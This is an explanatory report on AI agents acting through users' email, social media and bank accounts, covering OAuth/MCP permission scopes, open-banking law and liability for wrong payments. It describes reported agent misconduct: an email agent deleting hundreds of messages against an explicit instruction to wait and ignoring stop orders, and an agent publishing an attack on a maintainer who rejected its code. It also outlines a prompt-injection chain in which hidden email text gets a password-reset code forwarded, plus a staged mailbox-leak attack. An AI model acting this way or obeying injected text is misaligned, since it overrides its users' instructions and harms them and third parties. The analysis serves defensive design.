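Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A bank that supports MCP would run an MCP server, which offers functions such as "get balance" or "make payment" to any compatible agent. Authorisation is optional in MCP, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out rules for it based on OAuth.

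These rules make it easier for an agent to connect to a service it has never used before. When the agent's software sends a request, the server rejects it but indicates where to ask for permission. The software can then start the OAuth flow without a developer building a custom connection to that service.

MCP also ties each token to one server. The software has to name the server when it requests a token, and a server must reject any token issued for another. A token for the tenant's mailbox therefore won't work at the bank, even if the mail service leaks it.

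MCP does not make permissions more precise. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) notes that MCP's version of OAuth leaves scopes and delegation unchanged. Agents send ordinary bearer tokens, and the standards behind the core rules include neither Rich Authorization Requests nor DPoP, although optional extensions can add further methods. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) also describes MCP's scopes as coarse, in contrast to research systems that tie permission to single operations.

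If an agent needs more access during a task, the server can refuse the call and list the missing scopes. The agent's software should then request those scopes together with all the ones it requested earlier. The required scopes may depend on the details of the call, so a bank could require an extra scope for payments over $200. However, once the tenant approves that scope for one large payment, the new token also covers other large payments until it expires. An agent that starts with little access therefore tends to accumulate more as the task goes on.

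The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, says this approach supports long tasks in which an agent discovers what it needs along the way. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes asking once, at the start, for every scope that a series of steps will require. This would spare the tenant several consent screens, but the agent could already make payments while it was reading the mailbox, when a hidden instruction is most likely to reach it.

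A bank can still add its own checks on the details of each payment. PAuth, for example, runs as an addition to an MCP server and requires no changes to the server's existing tools. But developers cannot assume that the software they use to build agents will check these details. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited two popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and one from the payments company Stripe. It found that, by default, all three control which tools an agent can use but do not authorise each call separately. If a developer relies on these defaults and the bank checks only the scope, the model can send the tenant's money without any check on the amount or the payee.

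## Email, messaging and social media accounts

Permissions that don't limit the amount or payee of a payment usually don't limit the recipient or wording of an email either. An agent allowed to send email for the tenant can send the receipt to the landlord, but it can also send anything it finds in the mailbox to anyone.

People who get a message from a tenant's email address assume the tenant wrote it. An insulting or false message can therefore damage a tenancy or a friendship before the tenant knows it was sent, and a fraudster who can write from that address can easily deceive the tenant's contacts. The mailbox also holds messages that those contacts wrote in confidence and never agreed to let an agent read.

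### From the inbox to the bank account

Most online services let customers who have forgotten a password choose a new one through a link or a one-time code sent by email. Suppose that the tenant lets an agent read the mailbox and never connects it to the bank. The agent could still expose the bank account:

1. Somebody who knows the tenant's email address asks the bank to reset the password.
2. The bank emails a link or a code to the tenant.
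3. The agent reads the new message along with the rest of the mail.
4. Hidden text in another email leads the agent to pass the code on.
5. The attacker uses the code to set a new password and signs in as the tenant.

The $5,000 is now at risk, although the tenant only gave the agent permission to read email. This could also happen without an attacker. If the agent were trying to pay the bill and the bank had logged the tenant out, it might request a password reset and complete it without asking the tenant.

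Many banks require a further check before they reset a password, such as a code sent by text message or an approval in the bank's own app, which would stop the attack at the last step. Online shops that store a customer's card are often less strict. How easily an attacker can turn email access into financial access therefore depends on the weakest account that relies on the mailbox. A tenant can reduce the risk by giving the bank a separate email address that the agent cannot read.

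### Permissions in Gmail and Microsoft 365

Google offers separate Gmail permissions for reading and sending mail, but none for drafting alone, so an app that can write drafts can also send them. A narrower permission lets an app see labels and headers, including the subject line, but not the message body. That would hide a password reset link, but not the one-time codes that some services put in the subject line.

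An app with broad permission to read, write and send Gmail messages can also move them to the trash, where the user can still find them. Only an app with full access can delete messages immediately and permanently, and Google tells developers to request full access only if they need to do that. But according to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, every connection through IMAP, POP3 or SMTP, the older standards that ordinary mail programs use, requires full access. An agent that connects this way only to read mail can therefore also permanently delete it.

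Another Gmail permission covers settings and filters. An agent with this permission can create a filter that moves the bank's alerts out of the inbox before the tenant sees them.

Microsoft 365 has separate permissions for drafting and sending email. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* describes a connector that lets an agent read mail and prepare drafts but gives it no permission to send, so a person has to send each draft from Outlook. A hidden instruction could still make the agent write a bad draft, but the agent could not send it.

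A drawback of Microsoft's mail permissions is that an agent allowed to draft mail can also delete it. *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, which extends to shared mailboxes at work or school, lets an agent create, read, update and delete mail but not send it. Changing the contents of messages that are no longer drafts requires a further permission, *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, which an administrator must approve. This makes it harder for an agent to alter an old email that the organization might later need as evidence.

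In the electricity-bill case, a Gmail user could let the agent only read and send email. The agent couldn't delete anything, but it could send the wrong file to the wrong person. A Microsoft 365 user could instead let the agent read and draft email, which would prevent that mistake but allow the agent to delete the lease.

### Permissions on X and Meta's platforms

On X, the same permission lets an app publish and delete posts. X's *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Code Flow with PKCE* lists separate permissions to read direct messages and to send and manage them. The permission to read posts covers every post the user can see, including those from protected accounts, whose owners approve their followers. Access lasts two hours unless the app obtains the "offline.access" permission, which keeps it connected until the user revokes access.

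Meta divides permissions differently across its products. On Facebook Pages, the public profiles of businesses and organisations, a single permission covers creating, editing and deleting posts. Another has "read" in its name but also lets an app delete other users' comments. Instagram's messaging permission covers both reading and replying. Threads, Meta's text-based network, has the most precise permissions, with separate ones for publishing, deleting, reading replies and managing replies.

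| Account | Read | Draft only | Send or publish | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Separate | No such permission | Separate | To the trash: combined with reading and sending. Permanently: full access only |
| Microsoft 365 mail | Separate | Yes, but combined with deleting | Separate | Combined with drafting |
| X posts | Separate | No such permission | Combined with deleting | Combined with publishing |
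| X direct messages | Separate | No such permission | Combined with managing messages | Combined with sending |
| Facebook Pages | Separate | No such permission | Combined with editing and deleting | Combined with publishing |
| Instagram messages | Combined with replying | No such permission | Combined with reading | No separate permission |
| Threads | Separate | No such permission | Separate | Separate |

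These permissions do not restrain an agent that works in the user's logged-in browser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) warns that agents controlling a visual interface bypass them altogether.

### Platform rules on automated posting

A platform's rules can forbid actions that its permissions technically allow. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, do not allow an app to act automatically in a user's account just because the user has approved it through OAuth. The developer must also describe the kinds of action, get the user's express consent to them, and stop as soon as the user opts out.

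X allows ordinary automated posts if they are not spam, but it bans automated likes and requires written approval before an AI system can write replies. In February 2026, it also restricted automated replies through its API, the official interface for software, except for enterprise plans and public utility apps (PiunikaWeb, 2026). X requires developers to label automated accounts and use only the official API. These rules suit a bot with its own account better than a personal account where an agent writes one post in ten, and it is unclear whether the personal account would need a label.

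The penalty falls on the user as well as the developer. X warns that it may permanently suspend an account for automating its website, so a user could lose an account because a browser agent posted one harmless message. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 9 October, also make users responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf.

Meta relies more on approving apps in advance. According to Meta's *Create Posts*, an app that has not passed review can publish on Threads only from the accounts of its developer and testers. Review may keep out careless or dishonest developers, but it does not check each post.

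Meta has also used its rules to exclude rival assistants. In October 2025, it barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the WhatsApp interface for businesses, leaving only Meta AI. It readmitted them in March 2026 for a fee, which the European Commission (2026) provisionally considered equivalent to the ban. On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while its investigation continued, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted interim measures requiring Meta to restore third-party AI assistants' access*. The order covers assistants that people write to on WhatsApp and does not give an outside agent the right to read or answer a user's private chats.

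### An agent deletes its user's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort email. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then connected it to a larger, real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don’t action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway, TechBriefly (2026) reported.

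Yue sent the agent instant messages ordering it to stop, but they had no effect. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the screenshots of these messages that Yue posted. Unable to stop the agent from a phone, Yue ran to the Mac mini where it was operating. Afterwards the agent produced an apology and a promise that "It won't happen again", according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

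According to the headline of LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the text below it reports hundreds of emails deleted or archived. The article also reports that the failure came during compaction, in which agent software replaces a long conversation with a summary because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The summary probably left out Yue's instruction to wait. If so, the test inbox gave false reassurance because it was too small to trigger compaction.

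The agent could delete and archive mail, although its task was only to make suggestions. Read-only access would have blocked every deletion, regardless of what the model had forgotten. A rule requiring confirmation first would also have worked if the software had enforced it outside the conversation. The agent's promise to Yue is a much weaker safeguard because it is also text in the conversation, which a later summary can omit.

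### An agent attacks a stranger's reputation

The same month, an account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The account responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

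The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement quoted in Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator usually answered news of comments on the agent's work with "you respond, dont ask me". After the complaints began, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the attack appeared.

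Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human did everything. The proposal, the attack and a later apology came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. However, nobody can verify the anonymous operator's story, and the only activity logs are on GitHub. The 75% is only a careful guess by the person attacked.

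The operator had taken the sensible precaution of running the agent on an isolated virtual computer with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. This did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish to the whole internet. Holding each post as a draft until the operator approved it would have given a careful operator a chance to stop the attack, but would not have helped if the operator wanted the post to appear.

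### Reading mail can be enough to leak it

Researchers staged an attack on ChatGPT disguised as an office email about restructuring. It required only permission to read the mailbox. The attack is evidence of what was possible in 2025, not that any customer was harmed.

Denying the agent permission to send email would not have prevented this leak, because the data could leave through the web. The risk depends on whether an agent that reads private messages can also send information to an address its user did not choose. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. A system that blocked unfamiliar destinations, or showed the user the exact data before submitting it, would have stopped the leak even if the model treated the email as genuine.

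The tenant's task is harder to protect in this way because the agent has to read the mailbox and then send a message. The mail service could limit the agent to sending one attachment, and only to the landlord. But Gmail's permissions have no setting for restricting recipients or attachments, so the agent's own software would have to enforce the limit.

### Unsending, restoring and deleting

Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds, during which the sender can cancel it. This helps someone who notices a wrong address while pressing the button. It is much less useful when an agent sends the message, because the user may be asleep and messages sent through Gmail's API normally go out without the delay. Once another company's mail server has accepted a message, the sender generally cannot withdraw it.

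A longer delay would give the tenant time to look, but Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message already in the queue. The software therefore has to check the recipient and the approval again just before sending. It also needs to handle cases where the confirmation that a message was sent is lost, because the agent may otherwise send it twice.

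Deleted mail is easier to recover than sent mail. Gmail keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so a user like Yue, who sees the deletions happening, can probably restore the messages unless the agent has deleted them permanently. A tenant who doesn't look for a deleted lease until a dispute arises the following year can't restore it. The landlord may have a copy, but the tenant would not want to depend on the other party to the dispute.

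An agent told to tidy a social media account can permanently delete years of writing. X requires apps that delete posts in bulk to warn users that they cannot recover the posts. Deletion does not remove copies that other people have made, however, so an owner who regrets a post may never get rid of it.

Shambaugh's case shows how fast the copies multiply. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair and quoted Shambaugh as saying things that an AI system had invented. The site took the article down and admitted the fabrication, but an archived copy remains. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, because it was the public record of what had happened. Removing the original post would have left Shambaugh with less evidence, while the accusations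 would have kept circulating.

### What the law offers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. They can also claim compensation if a breach of the rules harmed them, including for non-financial harm such as distress. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's highest court held that claimants must show actual damage, not only a breach.

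The regulation also exempts purely personal or household activity. If the tenant's agent emails bank statements to an acquaintance, the regulation may well not apply to the acquaintance. The tenant would then have to show that a company, such as the agent's provider, had failed in a legal duty, which is difficult if the agent did roughly what its permissions allowed. The US has no general federal equivalent, so a claim there depends largely on state law.

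Defamation law covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. It is hard to apply to much of what an agent might publish, because courts usually protect opinions, and an accusation of prejudice may count as one. Invented facts about someone's conduct are easier to sue over. A private person in the US must generally also prove that the publisher was at least negligent. Telling an agent to answer critics without asking the operator first is some evidence of negligence, but it is unsettled how courts will apply these rules to a post that no human read.

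The victim also needs somebody to sue. An agent can't be sued because it has no legal personality, the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh was anonymous, and US law usually shields websites from liability for what their users post. But if the operator is known, as when the tenant's agent publishes a false accusation against the landlord, the operator is the obvious defendant.

A customer claiming a payment refund knows whom to ask and for how much, and a $180 refund replaces the missing $180. The victim of a leak or a false accusation may have to identify the person responsible, prove fault and damage, and persuade a court to set the compensation. By then, the people who read the leaked statements or believed the accusation have had months to act on them.

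## Open-banking consent for reading accounts and making payments

Mail services and social networks decide which permissions to offer an outside agent. In many countries banks have less choice, because the law gives their customers a right to share their account data with other companies. This is known as open banking, which the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) describes as a relationship that enables consumers to transfer their information electronically from one firm to another. In the UK and the EU, customers can also authorise a company to start payments from their account (payment initiation).

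### What each permission allows

An agent that can only read the tenant's account can see the $5,000 balance and the amounts of earlier electricity bills. If those bills were between $160 and $190, it can notice that $1,800 is unusually high, and it can check the next day that the $180 left the account. But it cannot pay anybody. It also cannot tell from the account whether a new bill is genuine, because a list of transactions usually gives the payee's name but not their account number.

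Payment initiation lets the agent's software ask the bank to send $180 to the electricity company without needing to see the balance or any past payments. An agent with only this permission could lose the tenant's money but not leak their bank statements.

Most apps connect to banks through a hired data aggregator, such as Plaid, which maintains connections to many banks and passes the data on. By 2024, at least 100 million US consumers had authorised some company to access their financial data, according to the Congressional Research Service.

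### The US rule of 2024

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their accounts. Congress left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which finalised its rule, *Personal Financial Data Rights*, in October 2024. The rule requires all but the smallest banks to supply a customer's balance, upcoming bills and transaction history on request.

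A customer can send another company to collect this data. The rule calls such a company an authorised third party. To become one, it must:

1. tell the customer clearly which data it wants, from which bank, for what service and for how long;
2. promise to obey the rule's limits on what it does with the data;
3. get the customer's signature, on paper or electronically.

Only a "person" can be a third party, and in US financial law that word covers companies but not software. The company that runs the tenant's agent would therefore have to make the third party's promises. If that company used an aggregator, the aggregator would have to make most of the same promises to the tenant.

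An authorised third party may collect, use and keep only the data it reasonably needs for the service the customer requested. Providing a bill-paying service does not entitle it to sell the data or use it to target advertising. It may use the data to improve the service, but it is debatable whether that includes training an AI model. A company could plausibly argue that training on a customer's past payments helps its agent recognise bills, but using them to train a general chatbot would be much harder to justify.

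Consent lasts at most a year. If the tenant does not renew it, the company must stop collecting data and, in most cases, stop using and keeping what it already has. This limit would protect tenants who forget they connected an agent.

Under the rule, a bank cannot charge the customer or the third party for access. It can refuse a third party because of a specific risk, but it has to apply the same standard to everyone. A bank has sufficient reason to refuse a third party that provides no evidence of adequate data security, or one that doesn't publish its legal name and contact details. It could therefore turn away an agent company that hides its identity, but it would probably struggle to defend banning all AI agents from reading accounts.

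The rule does much less for payments. Banks must share the account and routing numbers that a company can use to collect money through the Automated Clearing House, the network behind US direct deposits and direct debits. These numbers have no spending limit. If the agent gave them to the electricity company, the tenant would be relying on the company to collect $180 and not $1,800. To reduce the risk, a bank may provide a substitute account number, which it can cancel without closing the account.

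Sharing the numbers is also different from accepting an instruction to pay. The 2024 rule would not require banks such as JPMorgan to let outside agents make payments. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026) explains that the rule leaves payments to existing law.

### The rule in court and under revision

Forcht Bank and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB issued the rule, arguing that it went beyond what Congress had authorised. After the change of administration in 2025, the CFPB's new leadership agreed and asked the court to set the rule aside. In July the CFPB said it would write a replacement instead. In August it published a notice inviting comments, and it hoped to finish by the end of the year, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*.

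The existing deadlines still applied, however. The largest banks had to comply by 30 June 2026, and they objected to spending heavily on a rule that the CFPB planned to rewrite. Ballard Spahr's *Judge delays effective dates of CFPB’s open banking rule* reports that Judge Danny Reeves, of the federal court in eastern Kentucky, issued an injunction because a new rule was unlikely to arrive before the deadline. He also found that the CFPB had probably exceeded its authority. The case went to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which put it on hold while the CFPB worked on the revision.

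The 2024 rule is still law, but an injunction bars the CFPB from enforcing it. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state officials might argue that they can enforce the rule. New York legislators have proposed a state version that would ban fees, cover every kind of consumer financial product and fine banks up to $10,000 per violation. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

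By early August 2026, the CFPB had sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review, usually one of the last steps before publication. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the text was not yet public, and on 14 August *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) still described the rule as forthcoming. Publication would only open a public comment period, so the proposal would not immediately change the tenant's rights.

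The CFPB reportedly intends to let banks charge for data after a certain number of free requests. This could affect agents more than other apps, because an agent that checked the tenant's balance every hour would make about 720 requests a month, while a person might look ten times. Financial technology and retail groups urged the CFPB in July to reject the fees and the thresholds, according to the American Fintech Council's *Fintech, Digital Asset, and Merchant Groups Urge CFPB* (2026). Banks reply that secure connections cost money to run and that charging for access is normal in other industries.

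Some banks are setting prices for data access without waiting for the new rule. In September 2025, JPMorgan and Plaid announced a data-sharing agreement that includes prices, but they did not disclose them. JPMorgan had reportedly planned to charge payment-focused companies the most. It had argued that payments made directly from accounts may give consumers less protection than card payments. But the Congressional Research Service points out that banks also profit from card payments, so JPMorgan had a financial reason to discourage direct payments.

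The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill in Congress, would require aggregators to warn customers about the risks of screen scraping and let them opt out. Banks could not block screen scraping for customers who did not opt out. If this ban on blocking also covered AI agents, it could undermine the banks' restrictions on agents that log in with a customer's password.

### Whether an AI agent can be a "representative"

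Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a "consumer" is an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts for another person and owes that person fiduciary duties of care, loyalty, good faith and confidentiality. An AI agent cannot owe these duties because it is not a legal person, but the company that runs it could.

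The 2024 rule treated any company that completed the authorisation steps as a representative. In its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the CFPB asked whether "representative" should cover only those with fiduciary duties. Its eight questions on the subject do not mention AI, but the answer would affect every company that offers a financial agent.

The narrow reading has reasonable support in the text. Agents and trustees both owe fiduciary duties, so Congress may have had similar people in mind when it added "representative" to the list. But if every representative must be a fiduciary, the word seems to add little to "agent". Congress also told the CFPB to promote standardised data formats, which are more useful to companies' software than to a trustee who wants to read a bank statement.

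The narrow reading could protect the tenant from an agent that recommends whichever savings account pays its maker the largest commission, since this would conflict with the duty of loyalty. But it would also exclude companies that promise to handle data carefully without accepting fiduciary duties, which probably includes many budgeting apps. The CFPB asked how far this reading would limit competition with established banks. Another option would be to keep the 2024 definition for reading data and require a duty of loyalty only from companies whose agents choose financial products or move money.

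McLauchlan (2026), in *Feds release proposed open banking regulations*, reports that Canada's draft rules from June 2026 would make banks share account and transaction data on request, but that the country's open-banking system has no clear launch date.

### Licensed providers in the UK and the EU

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has covered both reading accounts and starting payments since 2018, and the UK kept very similar rules after it left the EU. A company that gathers a customer's account data must register with a financial regulator as an account information provider, while one that starts payments needs fuller authorisation as a payment initiation provider. Both must have insurance or a comparable guarantee against certain claims.

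Suppose that the tenant lives in London, with £5,000 in the account and a £180 electricity bill. If the agent's software works through a licensed payment initiation provider, the payment goes as follows:

1. The agent gives the provider the amount and the electricity company's account details.
2. The provider identifies itself to the bank and submits the payment.
3. The tenant approves the payment with the bank, usually in the bank's own app.
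4. The bank sends £180 to the electricity company and tells the provider that it has accepted the payment.

The law forbids the provider to hold the tenant's money or to change the amount or payee. The bank cannot require a contract with the provider before accepting the payment. It may block a provider only for objective reasons, backed by evidence, that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access. A bank would probably need a more specific reason than general distrust of AI agents to refuse a licensed provider.

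Permission to read an account must also be renewed periodically in the EU and UK. In the EU, the customer generally has to repeat the bank's security check every 180 days. In the UK, the account information provider must ask the customer to reconfirm consent every 90 days, but the customer does not have to return to the bank each time. Both periods are much shorter than the one year allowed under the US rule.

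### Strong customer authentication

The approval in step 3 is a legal requirement called strong customer authentication. When a customer accesses an account online or makes an electronic payment, the bank must check at least two of three things: something only the customer knows (such as a password), something only the customer has (such as a phone), and something the customer is (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the approval applies only to a specific amount and payee.

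This makes it harder for an agent to pay with a password alone. If the bank requires a fingerprint on the tenant's phone, an agent that runs on a laptop cannot finish the payment by itself. But the check only shows who approved the payment, not whether that person read the bill. A tenant who expects a request from the agent may approve it without noticing that the amount is £1,800 instead of £180.

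The rules let a bank skip the check for a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, once the customer has approved the series. This covers a fixed rent but not an electricity bill that varies. A bank may also skip the check for payees on a customer's trusted list, although a trusted payee can still receive too much. An agent that pays a varying monthly bill needs permission to pay different amounts within limits.

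### Variable recurring payments

The UK has developed such a permission. With a variable recurring payment, the customer sets limits at the bank once, and a licensed provider can then start payments within those limits. For the electricity bill, the tenant might choose:

- payee: the electricity company's account, and no other;
- maximum per payment: £200;
- maximum per calendar month: £200;
- end date: 30 November 2027.

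The provider sends these limits to the bank. The tenant reviews them on the bank's own screen and approves them with strong customer authentication. The bank stores them and checks every later request against them. If the next bill is £180, the bank can pay it without asking the tenant again.

These limits would stop several errors the agent might make. The bank would refuse the £1,800 payment because it exceeds £200, and it would refuse to pay an impostor because the permission does not list the impostor's account. After a £180 payment, the agent could send at most another £20 that month. Over twelve calendar months, it could move at most £2,400, all to a company that knows the tenant and can return an overpayment. A hidden instruction in an email could not raise these limits.

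Open-banking consent lets a user delegate access within real limits, and it already works without the bank having to understand what the agent was asked to do. A variable recurring payment has built-in fields to cover a whole year of bills, while a Rich Authorization Request does not.

The choice of limits still matters. With a calendar-month limit, the agent could pay £200 on 30 November and another £200 the next day. Starting the period on the day of consent would only move this gap to another date. If the limit were too low, the bank would refuse a £260 winter bill, and the tenant would have to approve a new permission or pay by hand.

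The payee limit can still fail if a counterfeit bill leads the tenant to approve an impostor's account at the start. The bank would then allow payments to that account every month. It would be safer for the electricity company to supply its account details directly to the provider, or for the tenant to choose an account that has received earlier payments.

Since 2022, nine large UK banks have had to offer variable recurring payments for sweeping, which means moving money between accounts that belong to the same customer. An agent could use these payments to move spare cash into a higher-interest savings account. Large US banks have no equivalent duty. The British rule suggests that a bank can allow such transfers safely if it knows the money is going to another account in the customer's name.

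Payments to businesses are less widely available. Banks and payment companies set up the UK Payments Initiative in 2025 to run a scheme for these payments, beginning with lower-risk payees such as utilities, government bodies and regulated financial firms. The tenant can use it for the electricity bill only if both the bank and the electricity company take part. A direct debit would be simpler for many people, but it lets the company decide how much to collect, and the customer sets no maximum at the bank.

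### New rules and regulators' positions

The EU is replacing PSD2. The Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation and an accompanying directive in November 2025. The European Commission's original proposal would require each bank to give customers a dashboard showing which companies have access to their accounts and let them withdraw that access. This would help a tenant who has connected several agents and forgotten about some of them. The new regulation has a transition period, so the PSD2 rules still govern payments for now.

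In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses open-banking providers, has said it will apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing separate ones. In January 2026 it opened a review of how AI could change retail financial services, including AI systems that act for customers. The existing rules deal well with a company that passes on a customer's instruction, but they are less clear when the instruction comes from software that chose the payment itself.

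### A licensed connection and an unlicensed agent

Suppose the London tenant's agent comes from an AI company with no financial licence. A licensed provider supplies the connection to the bank, but the agent decides whom to pay and how much.

The AI company may need its own licence even if a licensed provider submits every payment and the AI company never handles the money. It could argue that many shops already take bank payments this way without a licence. But a shop asks its customer to pay it a known sum, while an agent may choose payees and amounts on the customer's behalf. PSD2 exempts companies that supply only technical support, but this exemption does not cover account information or payment initiation services. The case for a licence is even stronger if the AI company itself shows customers the combined balances of their accounts, since this closely matches the legal description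 of an account information service.

The AI company could avoid much of this uncertainty by getting its own licence. Or the licensed provider could register the company as its agent, in the legal sense, and take responsibility for the payment services the company carries out on its behalf. Without either step, the tenant has to rely on three businesses with quite different duties.

The bank must authenticate the tenant, enforce the limits on a variable recurring payment and carry out the payment correctly, but it does not have to check whether the electricity bill is genuine. The licensed provider must pass on the amount and payee unchanged, protect the tenant's security details and use account data only for the service the tenant requested. If it breaks these rules, the tenant can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes without a court case.

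The AI company owes the tenant whatever its contract and general consumer law require. If it charges for the agent, UK law requires it to provide the service with reasonable care and skill. It must also follow data protection law when it handles the tenant's bank data. But if the company is unlicensed, the tenant generally cannot take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service and may have to sue.

If the AI agent misreads the bill and the tenant approves £1,800, the bank and the provider may both have followed the payment rules. The mistake is the AI company's, but that company has the fewest specific duties towards the tenant. If the provider had registered the company as its agent, the tenant would have a better claim against the provider, though the provider could still argue that reading a bill is not a payment service. If the bank paid £1,800 despite a £200 limit, the bank would be at fault.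 Whether the tenant gets a refund depends partly on whether the law treats the payment as authorised.

Under the US rule, the AI company would not need a licence to read the account. It could become an authorised third party and use Plaid as its aggregator, but it would have to make the tenant the promises the rule requires on data use, security and renewal. If a budgeting app collected the data first and passed it to the AI company, the app would have to bind the AI company by contract to most of the same obligations. The CFPB cannot enforce any of these duties while the injunction lasts. The rule also did not create any new liability for payments that go wrong.

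For now, private contracts between banks, aggregators and apps fill part of the gap. The subjects they cover include liability, insurance and audit rights, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. These contracts can determine which company pays another after a mistake, but the tenant usually doesn't negotiate them and may be unable to enforce them. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers already expect the growing use of agents in financial transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law.

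## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

A tenant whose agent pays the wrong amount, or the wrong company, will probably ask the bank for a refund. In the US, the bank's duty to refund depends on whether the payment was legally unauthorised. A payment can be a mistake, or even the result of a crime, and still count as authorised.

### Unauthorised payments in US law

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a payment is unauthorised if it meets all of these conditions:

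- a person other than the customer initiated it;
- that person had no actual authority to do so;
- the customer received no benefit from it.

This definition has an exception that matters a great deal for agents. A payment does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it an access device, which is a card, code or other means of getting into the account. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who has permission to make payments and exceeds it. The customer is fully liable for those payments until they tell the bank that this person is no longer allowed to make payments.

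The exception does not apply when a thief gets the card or password by robbery or fraud. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) treat a payment as unauthorised if a criminal made it with login details that came from a data breach or that the customer was tricked into revealing. A tenant who installed a fake agent app built to steal passwords would probably have the same protection.

### The customer's share of an unauthorised payment

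If a thief steals a debit card, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly the customer reports it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets three levels:

- **$50 at most**, if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is missing.
- **$500 at most**, if the customer takes longer.
- **No limit** on later payments, if a statement shows an unauthorised payment and the customer does not report it within 60 days. The customer is then liable for what the thief takes between the end of the 60 days and the report.

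Above $50, the customer pays only for losses that a faster report would have prevented. Suppose the tenant notices on Monday that the card is gone but does not call the bank until Friday. If the thief spent $1,800 on Tuesday, the tenant owes $50, because even a prompt report on Wednesday would have come too late. If the thief spent it on Thursday, the tenant owes $500.

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, carelessness does not increase the customer's share of the loss, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. A bank also cannot use a contract to raise the limits on the customer's liability.

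### Credit cards and other ways to pay

For credit cards, Regulation Z caps the customer's share of unauthorised use at $50, but its concept of authority is broader. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains that a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the customer's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for the customer. If the tenant gives an agent a card and tells it to spend no more than $200, the electricity company sees the card but not the limit. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (June 2026), a note from the US law firm Goodwin, concludes that apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

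Credit card customers also have a right to dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This could help if an agent orders a suitcase that never arrives. It does little to help with an overpaid electricity bill, because the company did supply the electricity.

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks go further than the law and promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised payments on both debit and credit cards, subject to conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the card issuer usually refunds the customer first, and can then pass the loss to the merchant's side unless the merchant has good evidence that the customer authorised the payment. The promise would probably reduce the tenant's $50 share of a theft to nothing, but it does not cover a payment that counts as authorised.

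An agent's choice of payment method determines the user's legal protection. Goodwin notes that state law governs wire transfers, and that even an unauthorised wire can bind the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure. New York's attorney general has challenged this view in a lawsuit against Citi, and in January 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the claim that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, covers part of a consumer's wire transfer. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose cheaper new methods, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), which may lack the protections of cards.

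### One $1,800 payment and five causes

The table gives the tenant's share of an $1,800 payment before any help from the card networks. The amounts apply if the tenant reports the problem within 60 days of the first statement that shows it.

| Cause | Debit card or bank account | Credit card | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
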